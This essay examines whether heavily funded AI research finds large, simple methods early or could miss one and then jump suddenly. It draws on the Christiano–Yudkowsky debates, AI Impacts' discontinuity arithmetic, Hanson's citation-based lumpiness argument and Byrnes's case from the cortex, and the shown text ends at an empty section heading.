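# Does AI research find its best ideas early? Search efficiency and the chance of sudden progress

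## What it means for a field to search its ideas efficiently

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve partly through more and better computers, and partly through better methods for building them. Forecasters disagree about how evenly those methods will arrive. Some hold the efficient-search view, that a research field with a great deal of money and talent finds its large, simple ideas early and then improves in small, frequent steps. Others hold the inefficient-search view, that a simple and very powerful method could stay undiscovered for years even in such a field, until somebody thinks of it and AI systems become much more capable almost at once. The difference matters for planning because a sudden jump could put one company or government far ahead of the rest with little warning.

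Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, briefly described the second possibility in a comment from about December 2021 on his own post, *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* (2021). The post argues that progress on AI tests looks smooth partly because of researchers' incentives. A reader had replied about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle intellectual work as broadly as people can. The reader wrote that new technologies tend to jump at the start, as with the first aeroplanes that could fly more than a few kilometres, whereas airliners now get modestly better each year. If AI is already a maturing technology, and larger versions of existing systems would be enough for AGI, the reader argued, then a jump would need some unusual break in progress elsewhere.

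Greenblatt answered that sudden progress could come from the discoveries themselves. "The discovery space is not guaranteed to be efficiently explored", he wrote, so simple discoveries with a high impact might come late. The discovery space is the set of methods that people could find in a field, whether or not anyone has found them. He was unsure how likely this was. Researchers in most fields with high investment seemed to him to explore the discovery space efficiently, with relativity in physics as a possible exception, but he did not think this pattern obviously applied to AI.

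This argument shows only that a large discovery could come late. Estimating how likely that is requires looking at the history of other fields and at how AI resembles or differs from them. The argument also depends heavily on the word "efficiently", which Greenblatt admitted to using loosely.

### Completeness, promptness and order

Calling a field's search efficient might mean that the search is complete, with no large gains left to find. It might also mean that the search is prompt, so that somebody finds a method soon after the necessary hardware and background knowledge exist. Or it could refer to the order of discovery, with the field finding its largest gains first.

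A field's search can be well ordered, prompt or complete without being all three. Suppose a field has three methods to find, which would make its machines ten times, three times and 1.2 times better. A small, poor field might take forty years to find the tenfold method and only then find the other two, in which case its order is perfect but its search is very slow. A rich field might find each method within a year of its becoming feasible and still find the tenfold one last, because that method required faster chips. Its search would be prompt, but its users would get their biggest improvement late. A field that takes a century to find all three methods has still searched completely.

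This choice affects what a forecaster can conclude. If fields search in order, finding the largest gains first, a long run of small gains is good evidence that only small gains remain. If they search promptly, the forecaster can conclude only that any method still missing that would bring a large gain probably became feasible recently or is not feasible yet. A field that searches promptly could therefore still jump if something outside it suddenly made a large gain available. The research group AI Impacts reasons this way about hardware in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). If adding computers brought outsized gains, developers would probably already be using enormous numbers of them, so a jump from hardware would require the opportunity to appear suddenly.

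The sense of efficiency most relevant to hidden ideas is promptness in finding the ones that could cause a jump. By this definition, a field searches efficiently if large gains that are simple to state and feasible to use do not stay unfound for long. Requiring completeness would be too strict, because any field that is still improving has something left to find. The definition includes feasibility because missing a method that needs a computer not yet built is not a failure of search. An unfound method is therefore one that would work with existing hardware and knowledge but that nobody has discovered.

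### Simple to state, hard to think of

Greenblatt later qualified the comment, noting that some discoveries could be very difficult to think of yet considerably simpler than current approaches. A method can be simple, meaning roughly that it takes few words or lines of code to write down, and still be hard to find if many wrong alternatives look equally promising or researchers learn little from a near miss.

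An idea can be short to describe but hard to find, like the code to a combination lock. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and at five seconds a try, someone would need about 58 days to go through them all. If the lock clicked whenever a dial reached the right digit, the same person would need at most sixty tries, or five minutes. The code would be no simpler, but the clicks would let the person find each digit separately. Researchers get similar feedback from an idea that already works a little in a crude form, but not from one that does nothing until all of its parts are in place, however short its final description.

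Greenblatt also wrote that no concrete action could or should be taken to resolve this kind of inefficiency. His usage therefore differs from the one in economics, where a trader can profit from an inefficient market by spotting a wrong price. In his sense, a field is inefficient when ideas stay unfound for a long time, which can happen even if everyone in it works sensibly, because nobody knows where to look.

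Simplicity matters to the forecast because it affects how many steps a discovery takes. AI Impacts sets out the reasoning under the name "one algorithm". A simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, perhaps one, so if it is also very valuable, each step has to bring a lot of progress. Intelligence could be like this. If so, either researchers are still missing the key insight, and finding it would produce a jump, or they already have it and mainly need more hardware.

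AI Impacts considers the argument weak because society has invented many simple things and jumps are still rare, so simplicity alone cannot make them likely. This reply has force against a general appeal to simplicity, but less against Greenblatt's caveat, which concerns only ideas that are both simple and hard to think of. Many simple inventions were easy to find, and their record is weak evidence about those that were hard to find.

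### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns this into arithmetic. For a measure that has been rising in a straight line,

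$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t$$

where $x_0$ is the last recorded value, $x_1$ the new one, $r$ the past progress per year and $t$ the number of years between the two records. In the group's worked example a measure stands at 600 units, has been growing by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress. Five of those years really did pass, which leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential growth the same calculation works on logarithms.

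The answer depends on the trend the analyst draws. If the measure had been growing by four units a year, the same leap to 800 would count as 45 years. Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, it records no discontinuity when a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once. Slow search and sudden jumps are related, but neither proves the other. A field could miss a simple idea for decades, then find it and only return to its old trend line.

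Computer chess is a good test of the definition because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has spent decades playing programs against one another and publishing their ratings. In the 2018 analysis, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of progress at earlier rates. Its fuller study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, gives four years and dates the jump to 2008. Much of the difference in size may come from subtracting the year in which the jump happened, since five years' worth of progress in one year is a gain of four years.

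The jump also did not come from one idea. The association began testing some programs on a much faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. Katja Grace, whose 2013 analysis AI Impacts quotes, noted that the average program on the list gained 120 points then. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, a 120-point lead means scoring about two thirds of the points in a match. Other rating lists had not changed their hardware and still recorded a large rise when the new program appeared, so the jump came partly from better software and partly from the faster machine.

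The chess jump was small by AI Impacts' standards. The group reports only discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, calls those of a hundred years or more "large", and reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that were both large and robust, from trends the researchers picked because a jump seemed likely.

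### What a better method is worth

AI researchers usually measure the value of a new method by how much computation it saves. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes algorithmic progress as improvements that let AI systems reach the same capabilities with less computation. These improvements can be in the algorithm itself, the data or the way developers train the system.

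Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of computation to train a system that passes a certain test, and someone invents a method that reaches the same score with 25. The laboratory can save 75 units, or it can keep using 100 and get a better system. That system would have needed 400 units under the old method, provided the fourfold saving still holds at that size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separately measures the computation saved at a fixed capability and the capability gained at a fixed amount of computation. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a real example of the saving. It came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation.

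According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the measured gain from a method depends strongly on how much computation developers use, and many gains that seem to come from a stream of new ideas may instead come from growing computing budgets. A method can therefore be public for years, look unremarkable in small experiments, and show a large benefit only when somebody runs it at scale. To an outsider this would look like a late discovery, even though researchers had already found the method.

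To convert a saving in computation into years of progress, we need to know how fast progress normally is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for large language models, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months, the made-up method is worth sixteen months of progress. That would be a good result, but too small to be the kind of break in the trend that AI Impacts looks for.

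A single idea that cut the computation required a thousandfold would equal between six and seven years of past progress, short of the ten-year threshold. Reaching ten years would take a saving of about 33,000-fold, which is more than the total gain of 22,000-fold that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites from an earlier study with the same eight-month rate. In a field that moves this fast, an advance could therefore transform the industry without counting as a ten-year discontinuity. The conversion from savings to years is also rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the computation required falls several-fold each year, but warns that the published estimates have very wide error bars.

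### A jump and a steep climb

Progress can be very fast without a hidden idea. Suppose that better methods make AI training three times more efficient every year for four years, and that in the fourth year somebody also finds a single trick that multiplies efficiency by 64. Efficiency rises 5,184-fold over the four years. It would rise by the same amount if nobody found such a trick but AI systems took over more and more of the research, and thousands of small improvements produced yearly gains of 3-fold, 6-fold, 12-fold and 24-fold.

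Only the first history contains a large idea that the field had missed. The second is a mild version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speed up the work further. AI Impacts points out that this "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it might feel like one to people living through it.

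Someone who holds the efficient-search view can therefore expect enormous change. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, on what continuous progress means. He expects that before AI can double economic output in a year, there will be AI that can raise it by, say, 50 per cent in a year. He thinks the gap between the two will be years, while others might say months or decades. Growth of 50 per cent a year would be continuous in his sense, but far faster than national economies normally grow.

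Outsiders can't easily tell the two histories apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) why language models seem to have sped up discovery in some fields more than in others. The number of newly discovered software security flaws has grown disproportionately, and one possible explanation is that people are spending a great deal of money looking for them. More searching can produce a burst of findings without any new insight. METR also considers that progress in some fields may be confidential. If a company made a hundred modest improvements in private and released them in one product, its rivals would see a single large improvement.

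## The case that heavy investment finds large, simple ideas early

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, who expects AI progress to be continuous, argued about this online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects a sudden jump. Another researcher in the discussion asked whether the Wright brothers had flown first because they knew something important that nobody else did. Christiano thought they had known a little that others didn't, but that it generally takes a lot to make something valuable. He summarized his view as two beliefs, that useful technology generally takes a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact, and that bigger returns generally draw more people, which he called a slightly weaker fact about sociology.

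Either belief alone makes a large gain from little work unlikely in a big industry. Suppose somebody hopes to make AI training ten times cheaper with a weekend's work. If useful technology takes a lot of work, the idea will need months of engineering before it does much, and the savings will come gradually as engineers finish each piece. If large returns attract many people, thousands have already been looking for a saving that big, and one of them has probably found it. The weekend project can succeed only if both beliefs are wrong about its idea. If one valuable idea in ten needs little work, one in ten has been missed by everyone else, and the two properties are unrelated, only one idea in a hundred has both.

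The properties may well be related, though. Ideas that take little work are quick to try, so rivals ought to find them first, which would make the combination even rarer. But an idea that sounds hopeless will attract few rivals, however little work it needs.

Christiano was more confident of this pattern in areas that more people had already searched. Earlier that month, he and Yudkowsky had discussed AI systems that start working only when somebody tells their developers about a missing trick. Christiano expected this to happen all the time in individual projects but not at the leading edge, where developers have already found the easy improvements. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware, and he expected spending eventually to reach trillions. But he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if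 a field that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single year, because the easy gains would not have had time to run out.

Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explains the point in terms of incentives. If a trivial change would make an AI company's product ten times better, the company will already have made it. Alexander imagines a firm that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. This could happen only if the chief executive had ignored an obvious way to make money for years. Even so, Alexander reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within one year without first having doubled over a four-year period.

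Yudkowsky agreed that useful technology often takes a lot of work, but thought the conclusion also required the work to cost something like $100 billion, several parties to invest $10 billion beforehand, and that first $10 billion to buy much of the benefit. He said the job sometimes takes 20 people or 200, and core research teams often don't scale well past 50. This is a fair criticism of the belief about work. Fifty people working for two years is a lot of effort compared with a weekend but very little compared with the AI industry. The belief therefore rules out a lone inventor more firmly than a small laboratory, and the case against the laboratory depends mostly on rivals.

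### Trusting a pattern before knowing its cause

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that a pattern from other industries was strong evidence about AI, since undiscovered facts can surprise even a perfectly efficient market. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended the inference. He said that if people in a great many fields very rarely discover facts with an immediate impact, one could treat each field as a separate case and learn nothing about AI from the others. But he thought it just as reasonable to infer that some unidentified cause makes such discoveries rare, and to expect it to keep doing so until there is evidence to the contrary.

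His example was a random sentence generator that produces the claim "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home". Someone who knows only that Alice lives in the United States and has a home should still give the claim less than a 10 per cent chance, simply because most people don't own a fake skeleton. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise that figure a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot.

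Shah started from about a 5 per cent chance that AI would make the relevant kind of jump, supposing that one technology in twenty, nuclear weapons, had done so. This figure is a placeholder that a proper historical count could replace.

Good evidence could change this starting figure a lot. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. If AI had a feature five times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, the odds would rise to 5 to 19, or about 21 per cent. A feature twenty times as common would raise the chance to just above one half. Shah knew of no such feature. Nuclear weapons exploited entirely new physics, and he thought most of the disagreement was about whether general intelligence involves anything equally new. He guessed that it does not, because he saw no reason to think the human brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

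Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the conversation, suggested that a common cause might lie in the people doing the searching, even if physics and intelligence themselves have little in common. If people rarely make great leaps of insight, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was reluctant to put the probability of a huge jump in AI above 5 per cent just because one might be possible for reasons he did not know. He could not see how to do that without giving similarly high odds to countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. For example, the investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and although Thiel had made a great deal of money overall, Karnofsky did not think any of those companies had come close to achieving their plans.

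AI Impacts gives much the same answer to the "one algorithm" argument, which holds that intelligence may be a simple idea. Supporters of the argument point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, or that the mental moves a person needs to play Go might suffice for much other intellectual work. AI Impacts replies that jumps have been rare even though many past inventions were simple, so supporters need a strong reason to think that intelligence is simpler still, and it knew of none.

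The group would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and if very simple innovations also caused jumps that researchers had overlooked. But AI Impacts bases its low rate on technologies in general and gives no separate figure for very simple ones, which the second condition is about.

### How small gains add up to a smooth curve

Greenblatt looked for the missing cause in a follow-up post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, which he wrote partly in response to these conversations. A "gears level" explanation is one that shows the mechanism at work. He was puzzled that performance had risen steadily in many areas, because machine learning had seen few meaningful advances and each should have caused a spike.

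Perhaps aircraft improve steadily because engineers work on many parts at once. If each team works on a different component, one team's bad year will usually coincide with another's good year. Greenblatt admitted that he knew nothing about aircraft. AI models have fairly uniform designs, without many parts worth improving separately, but training them also depends on chips, fast code, methods for dividing the work among machines and many settings. If computing power is what limits AI, steady gains in these areas would make AI progress steady too. Developers might even design future systems with more parts so that more people could work on them.

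Progress might also depend mainly on what researchers know. People learn at fairly stable rates, so a field could advance steadily even if it had to solve a few hard problems. Greenblatt thought this would be very difficult to test. He also suggested that discoveries may be small and numerous, which would smooth progress even if they all improved the same component. A reader who replied to the post found this explanation the most convincing.

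For the same average progress, many small ideas produce steadier gains than a few large ones. For example, two fields might each gain 50 points a year on average. In one, researchers try 100 ideas a year, each with an even chance of adding one point. In the other, they try two, each with an even chance of adding 50 points. The first field will gain between 40 and 60 points in about 96 years out of 100. The second will gain nothing in a quarter of years, 50 points in half and 100 points in a quarter.

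More generally, if a field tries $n$ independent ideas of equal value and each works with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its yearly gain, as a fraction of the average gain, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

This is 10 per cent for the field with 100 ideas and 71 per cent for the field with two. Trying four times as many ideas halves the percentage.

The result depends on the ideas being independent. If all 100 rely on the same new chip or the same theory, they tend to succeed or fail together. A correlation of only 0.1 between every pair would raise the variation from 10 per cent to 33 per cent, and trying more ideas would then barely reduce it.

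The reader who replied to Greenblatt added that variation falls as more people search, because each has a roughly independent chance of discovering something. This is right if the newcomers make more small discoveries. But if one undiscovered method is worth 50 points, doubling the number of researchers should only make them find it sooner, and it will still be worth 50 points.

The reader's other explanation for that case was that high-impact discoveries happen early, because researchers pursue them deliberately and can also stumble on them by more routes. A field that has been large for many years would then have already made most of its jumps. The point about stumbling is less persuasive for ideas that, like the combination lock, give no feedback until they are complete.

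Greenblatt also left open the possibility that some unknown factor smooths progress in many fields, which is close to Shah's position, or that people are wrong to expect progress to come in jumps.

### Whether AI innovation is unusually lumpy

The economist Robin Hanson, who first debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large packages instead of many small ones. In a March 2018 blog post, he argued that a large body of research on innovation shows that most of the value usually comes from many small improvements. He accepted exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but saw no sign that computer science or AI was one.

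Lumpiness affects how much warning people can expect. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson imagines that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on one large discovery, there is a half-per-cent chance of it arriving each year. If it depends on thousands of small ones, it will take roughly 200 years, perhaps 10 per cent more or less, and people who are only halfway there can be confident that it won't arrive the next year. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks much too slow, but it was a forecast about speed rather than lumpiness, and smooth progress can also be fast.

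Hanson used citations to measure how lumpy progress is. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have a more unequal distribution of them. He relied on a March 2018 paper in *Science* that divided each research paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, so a paper with 30 citations scores 3 if the average is 10. On this scale, the distribution of citations follows the same curve in most disciplines. Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to follow it too, and said that a clear departure could change his mind. But he gave no figures for machine learning, so the data support his claim about research in general, while his claim about AI remains a prediction.

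Citations may also be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Hanson added to his post that researchers might cite papers by rank, so that the year's best paper gets a similar share of citations whether it contains a modest improvement or a revolution. Every discipline would then have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on patent values might be more directly relevant.

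*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the word, raises the more basic doubt that the shared curve may itself be lumpy. The *Science* paper fitted a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the scores form a bell curve. If that bell curve has a standard deviation of, for illustration, 1.1, the top 1 per cent of papers collect about 11 per cent of all citations and the top 10 per cent about 43 per cent. Hanson can fairly say that the most-cited papers account for a minority of the total, but papers in the top 1 per cent still average about eleven times as many citations as the overall mean. Showing that AI is no lumpier than other fields would therefore not rule out a very large discovery in AI.

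Small insights could also produce a jump by themselves if AI systems improved only once the last of them was in place. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. The largest possible nuclear explosion stayed at zero through many small improvements, then rose to 22 kilotons of TNT when they were combined. Hanson emphasises the opposite effect in the AI Impacts interview, where he says that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work, which spreads out their benefits. He recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. But locomotives, unlike the bomb, were useful at every stage of their development.

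### Where one field ends and another begins

Christiano expects smooth progress in crowded fields, so his prediction depends heavily on what counts as a field. One reader of the 2021 conversations pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. Similarly, if a small group invented a new kind of AI, a defender of the efficient-search view could say afterwards that AI was crowded but this approach was not. If defenders can explain any outcome this way, the view predicts very little.

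Christiano's answer was to define the field by the task. It would surprise him if a little-studied technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens but thought it accounts for a minority of progress. Defining the field by the task makes his view testable, because a forecaster can name the task in advance. It also implies that narrower measures will be jumpier, since if an area that makes up 1 per cent of a field doubles its output, the field's output grows by only 1 per cent. But such an average can hide what matters most, as the atomic bomb programme was a small part of all military research.

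Yudkowsky thought that even a well-funded field can leave large gaps. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but he said no other medium-sized team with a large company's hardware was trying to build anything like it. In a debate with Christiano, he said that advances very often come in places "where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Christiano had already argued that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that even this one was worth only a few years of progress. By his argument, such jumps should become rarer as large laboratories move into more areas.

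The large number of people in AI may also be a result of smooth progress. If a field offers many small, profitable improvements, ordinary researchers can contribute to it and companies will hire them. If it offers only a few large improvements that are very hard to find, most people will work elsewhere. Their number would then be good evidence that small improvements are available now, but weak evidence that no large one remains.

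Startups seem to contradict the efficient-search view, because small companies regularly beat large ones that had every reason to get there first. A defender of the view replied that the failed startups have to be counted too. If startups as a group returned 100 per cent when the rest of the economy returned 5, investors would clearly be missing something, but a return of 10 per cent would look like ordinary compensation for risk. The defender also noted that a handful of people can make a hit video game, while companies building self-driving cars need billions of dollars before they have much to sell. Even so, he or she had some sympathy for the idea that the first transformative AI would resemble the hit game.

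Ordinary returns are also compatible with very large jumps. Suppose investors put $1 million into each of 100 startups, 99 fail, and the last one pays back $110 million. The investors have earned only 10 per cent, even though progress in the successful company's market came all at once. None of them overlooked a bargain, because nobody could tell beforehand which company would succeed.

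## The case that a simple and powerful method is still unfound

Rob Bensinger, who had raised the question of what the Wright brothers knew, called such knowledge a secret, a term he took from Peter Thiel. A secret is important information that few or no people know and that gives its holder an edge. Bensinger suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how common secrets are, and about how much faster people find them when they are worth more. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to accept that the Wrights had a secret, but only because aviation was then a tiny industry and the invention was worth almost nothing by itself.

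A reader of the conversation suggested that the Wrights might have known that a pilot needed training before the first flight. Flying doesn't come naturally to people, and anyone who tries to learn on a first flight will probably crash, because landing is harder than taking off. So the Wrights tied an aircraft without an engine to the ground and flew it like a kite. Their rivals were unlikely to discover this by trial and error, since one error could kill them. The reader added that some secrets are safe because they are hard to prove. Someone certain that powered flight was possible could convince others only by building an aeroplane. An AI researcher with a new method might have the same trouble if it worked only in a large and expensive training run.

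Bensinger's main point was about facts that nobody knows yet, whereas the Wrights already had their secret. Even if AI researchers act on every promising idea as quickly as traders do in an efficient market, such a market "isn't omniscient". He could understand someone dismissing a sudden jump from an obscure method because they knew enough about intelligence to see that the existing route leads to AGI, but he was confused by people getting a figure like 5 per cent from the field's efficiency alone.

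The comparison with a market slightly understates the case for the efficient-search view. Traders mostly react to news, whereas AI researchers work to find new facts, so a bigger field should also make discoveries sooner. Bensinger's point is strongest for ideas that would not be much easier to find with more researchers.

### A bomb foretold in 1800

Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that completely new physics would one day let people build bombs that could destroy cities. That person would have to guess whether governments or a lone mad scientist would build the first one. The scientist would need to know something that few others knew and be able to act on it with few resources, so that story is less likely, but perhaps not dramatically less likely. It sounds absurd mostly because a bomb that can destroy a city sounds absurd. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials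 and a huge industrial project, but only because of how the physics works. If they had been easier to build, one person might have done it quietly, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

Another reader thought someone in 1800 could have done better than this by reasoning that people and nature had already combined ordinary materials in countless ways without flattening a city, so a bomb that could do so would probably need something unusual and expensive. The same reasoning would count against a cheap, powerful method in AI, at least one that uses familiar ingredients. But a critic pointed out that scientists in 1800 knew far too little physics to rule out such a bomb, and that AI researchers may be equally ignorant about intelligence.

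Bensinger also used the story to ask how powerful the bomb would be, and whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. The person in 1800 could learn almost nothing about this from the history of boats and buildings, which mostly grew gradually. He thought the first steam engines and telescopes were just as poor a guide to the first AGI. Similarly, the fact that most shops don't sell books is no reason for a customer in a bookshop to worry that it may not have the right book.

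Rohin Shah kept his estimate at 5 per cent because he saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the bomb. Bensinger answered that he wasn't relying on anything mysterious, since human brains already exist. He thought a closer comparison would be an alien telling people that the bomb would use processes like those in the Sun. Shah replied that how much this hint helped would depend on what people knew about the Sun. If they thought it was an enormous fire, they should expect the bomb to be a bigger version of existing ones.

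People could have worked out that the Sun wasn't a fire, because a Sun made of coal would burn out within a few thousand years. Later in the nineteenth century, physicists calculated how long it could shine by shrinking under its own gravity, and geologists found that the Earth had to be older than that, so the Sun had to have some unknown source of energy. One reader of the conversation saw this as the main difference from AI, where no similar calculation shows that the brain couldn't be a scaled-up version of existing systems. Without such a calculation, people who expect a new method need other evidence that brains do something different.

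### Yudkowsky's missing predecessors

In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted that the slightly worse system would exist but doubted that it would have much effect, because a system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability. He noted that an almost-critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only about an hour. He also asked for an example of an earlier paper that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth as many transactions.

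Yudkowsky's main example was chimpanzees, which have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to make nuclear engineering possible, even though selection had never favoured skill at it. Yudkowsky inferred that some designs for a mind generalise far more widely than very similar designs, and that AI developers could find one by chance.

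Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that abilities nobody is selecting for can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he argued that it should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't matter if the widely generalising design is there to be found. Both points can be right. Developers' incentives affect how many useful systems come before such a design, and the chimpanzee comparison shows only that a large gain from a small change is possible.

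The chimpanzee comparison has another explanation. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who took part in the discussions, summarised the gradualists as saying that human brains merely crossed a threshold at which knowledge could build up over generations, and that culture then accounted for most of the gap in ability. If so, AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of what separates people from chimpanzees.

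Yudkowsky made a related argument about people. He had heard that Steve Jobs, with almost unlimited money, could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as himself to run Apple. If there was no close second among billions of people, Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect one among a handful of AI projects. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought ordinary statistics could explain the shortage of people like Jobs. If three unrelated talents are each found to the required degree in one person in a hundred, only one person in a million has all three.

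In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. One estimate was that the best version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as much. Christiano wasn't shocked by the improvement. He guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, and few people had been working on the problem. Yudkowsky replied that AGI might come from a similarly neglected area, and Christiano agreed that his own view depended on this being wrong. He expected any line of research close to world-changing AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and said that a big application from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view.

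### The cortex as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, made a more detailed case for an unfound method in a 2025 online essay. Groups of people can start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help, so he argues that some learning algorithm must be capable of it. Byrnes expects that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will never be able to do this.

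Byrnes's proof that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a fairly uniform system of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells, that starts out random and learns from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes argues that anyone with a complete and correct theory could write a program that sees, talks, reasons and runs companies. Existing simulations are toys, so he concludes that nobody has found the algorithm yet, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

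He then argues that it can't be very complicated, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body as well as the brain. A rough calculation supports part of this. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 775 megabytes. One of Byrnes's readers put the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion, and storing one byte for each would take about 130,000 times as much space as the genome provides. Genes therefore can't specify each of an adult's connections and must set up a brain that forms them through growth and learning.

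Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that the same human brain invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers from all this that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. He thinks AI companies are making up for its absence with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

He also thinks LLMs learn in the wrong way. They get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes it unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. Children can do more than imitate, as when deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one. Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any language would do the same.

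Byrnes concedes that late breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make somebody very rich. He offers a few counterexamples and points out that famous mathematical problems can stay unsolved for a long time even when their solutions are elegant, but he considers the cortex his best argument. He guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away, and expects it to need little computing power and to surpass people soon after it first looks promising.

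### Whether the brain does anything new

The cortex shows that a physical system can learn as people do, but a short program might not be able to. One reader expected the brain to look complicated even after scientists understood it, and thought it odd to argue for something simpler than an LLM by pointing to something messier. The genome calculation doesn't rule this out. The basic recipe for training an LLM fits in a few pages, so the brain's could be thousands of times longer and still fit in the genome's 775 megabytes. Another reader suspected that some of the recipe isn't in the genes. If the brain's abilities depend on many evolved details, researchers would have to recover them piece by piece, and no single discovery would cause sudden progress.

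Another objection is that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, and that these alternatives, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without clearly beating it. One reader took this to suggest that all of these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the whole approach. The designs process text differently but learn in much the same way, by predicting what comes next. Their record is good evidence that researchers have thoroughly searched one region of the discovery space, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

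Heavy investment may narrow the search. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years because it led companies to stop publishing their best research and drew attention away from everything except LLMs. If he is right, fewer people are looking for a different method than the size of the field suggests.

Existing networks may also already do what the cortex does. One reader deferred to Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Brains can't adjust their connections in quite the way artificial networks do, so scientists might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the cortex. A reader who had modelled deeper parts of the brain thought LLMs lacked what those parts do. If so, the missing method would be an addition to LLMs, and the companies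 with the best LLMs would be well placed to find it.

The example of Nicaraguan children is also less decisive than it looks. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, artificial agents that started with no language developed signals with consistent meanings while working together in a simulated world. The signals were far simpler than a human language, but the result suggests that inventing a language depends partly on having others to communicate with.

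Another reader asked why anyone should expect a breakthrough within ten years when neuroscientists have been studying the brain for so long. The best answer was an estimate that buying as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Small groups have only recently been able to afford experiments on that scale, so their failure to find a method that requires them is weak evidence that no such method exists.

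### What language models could do by late 2026

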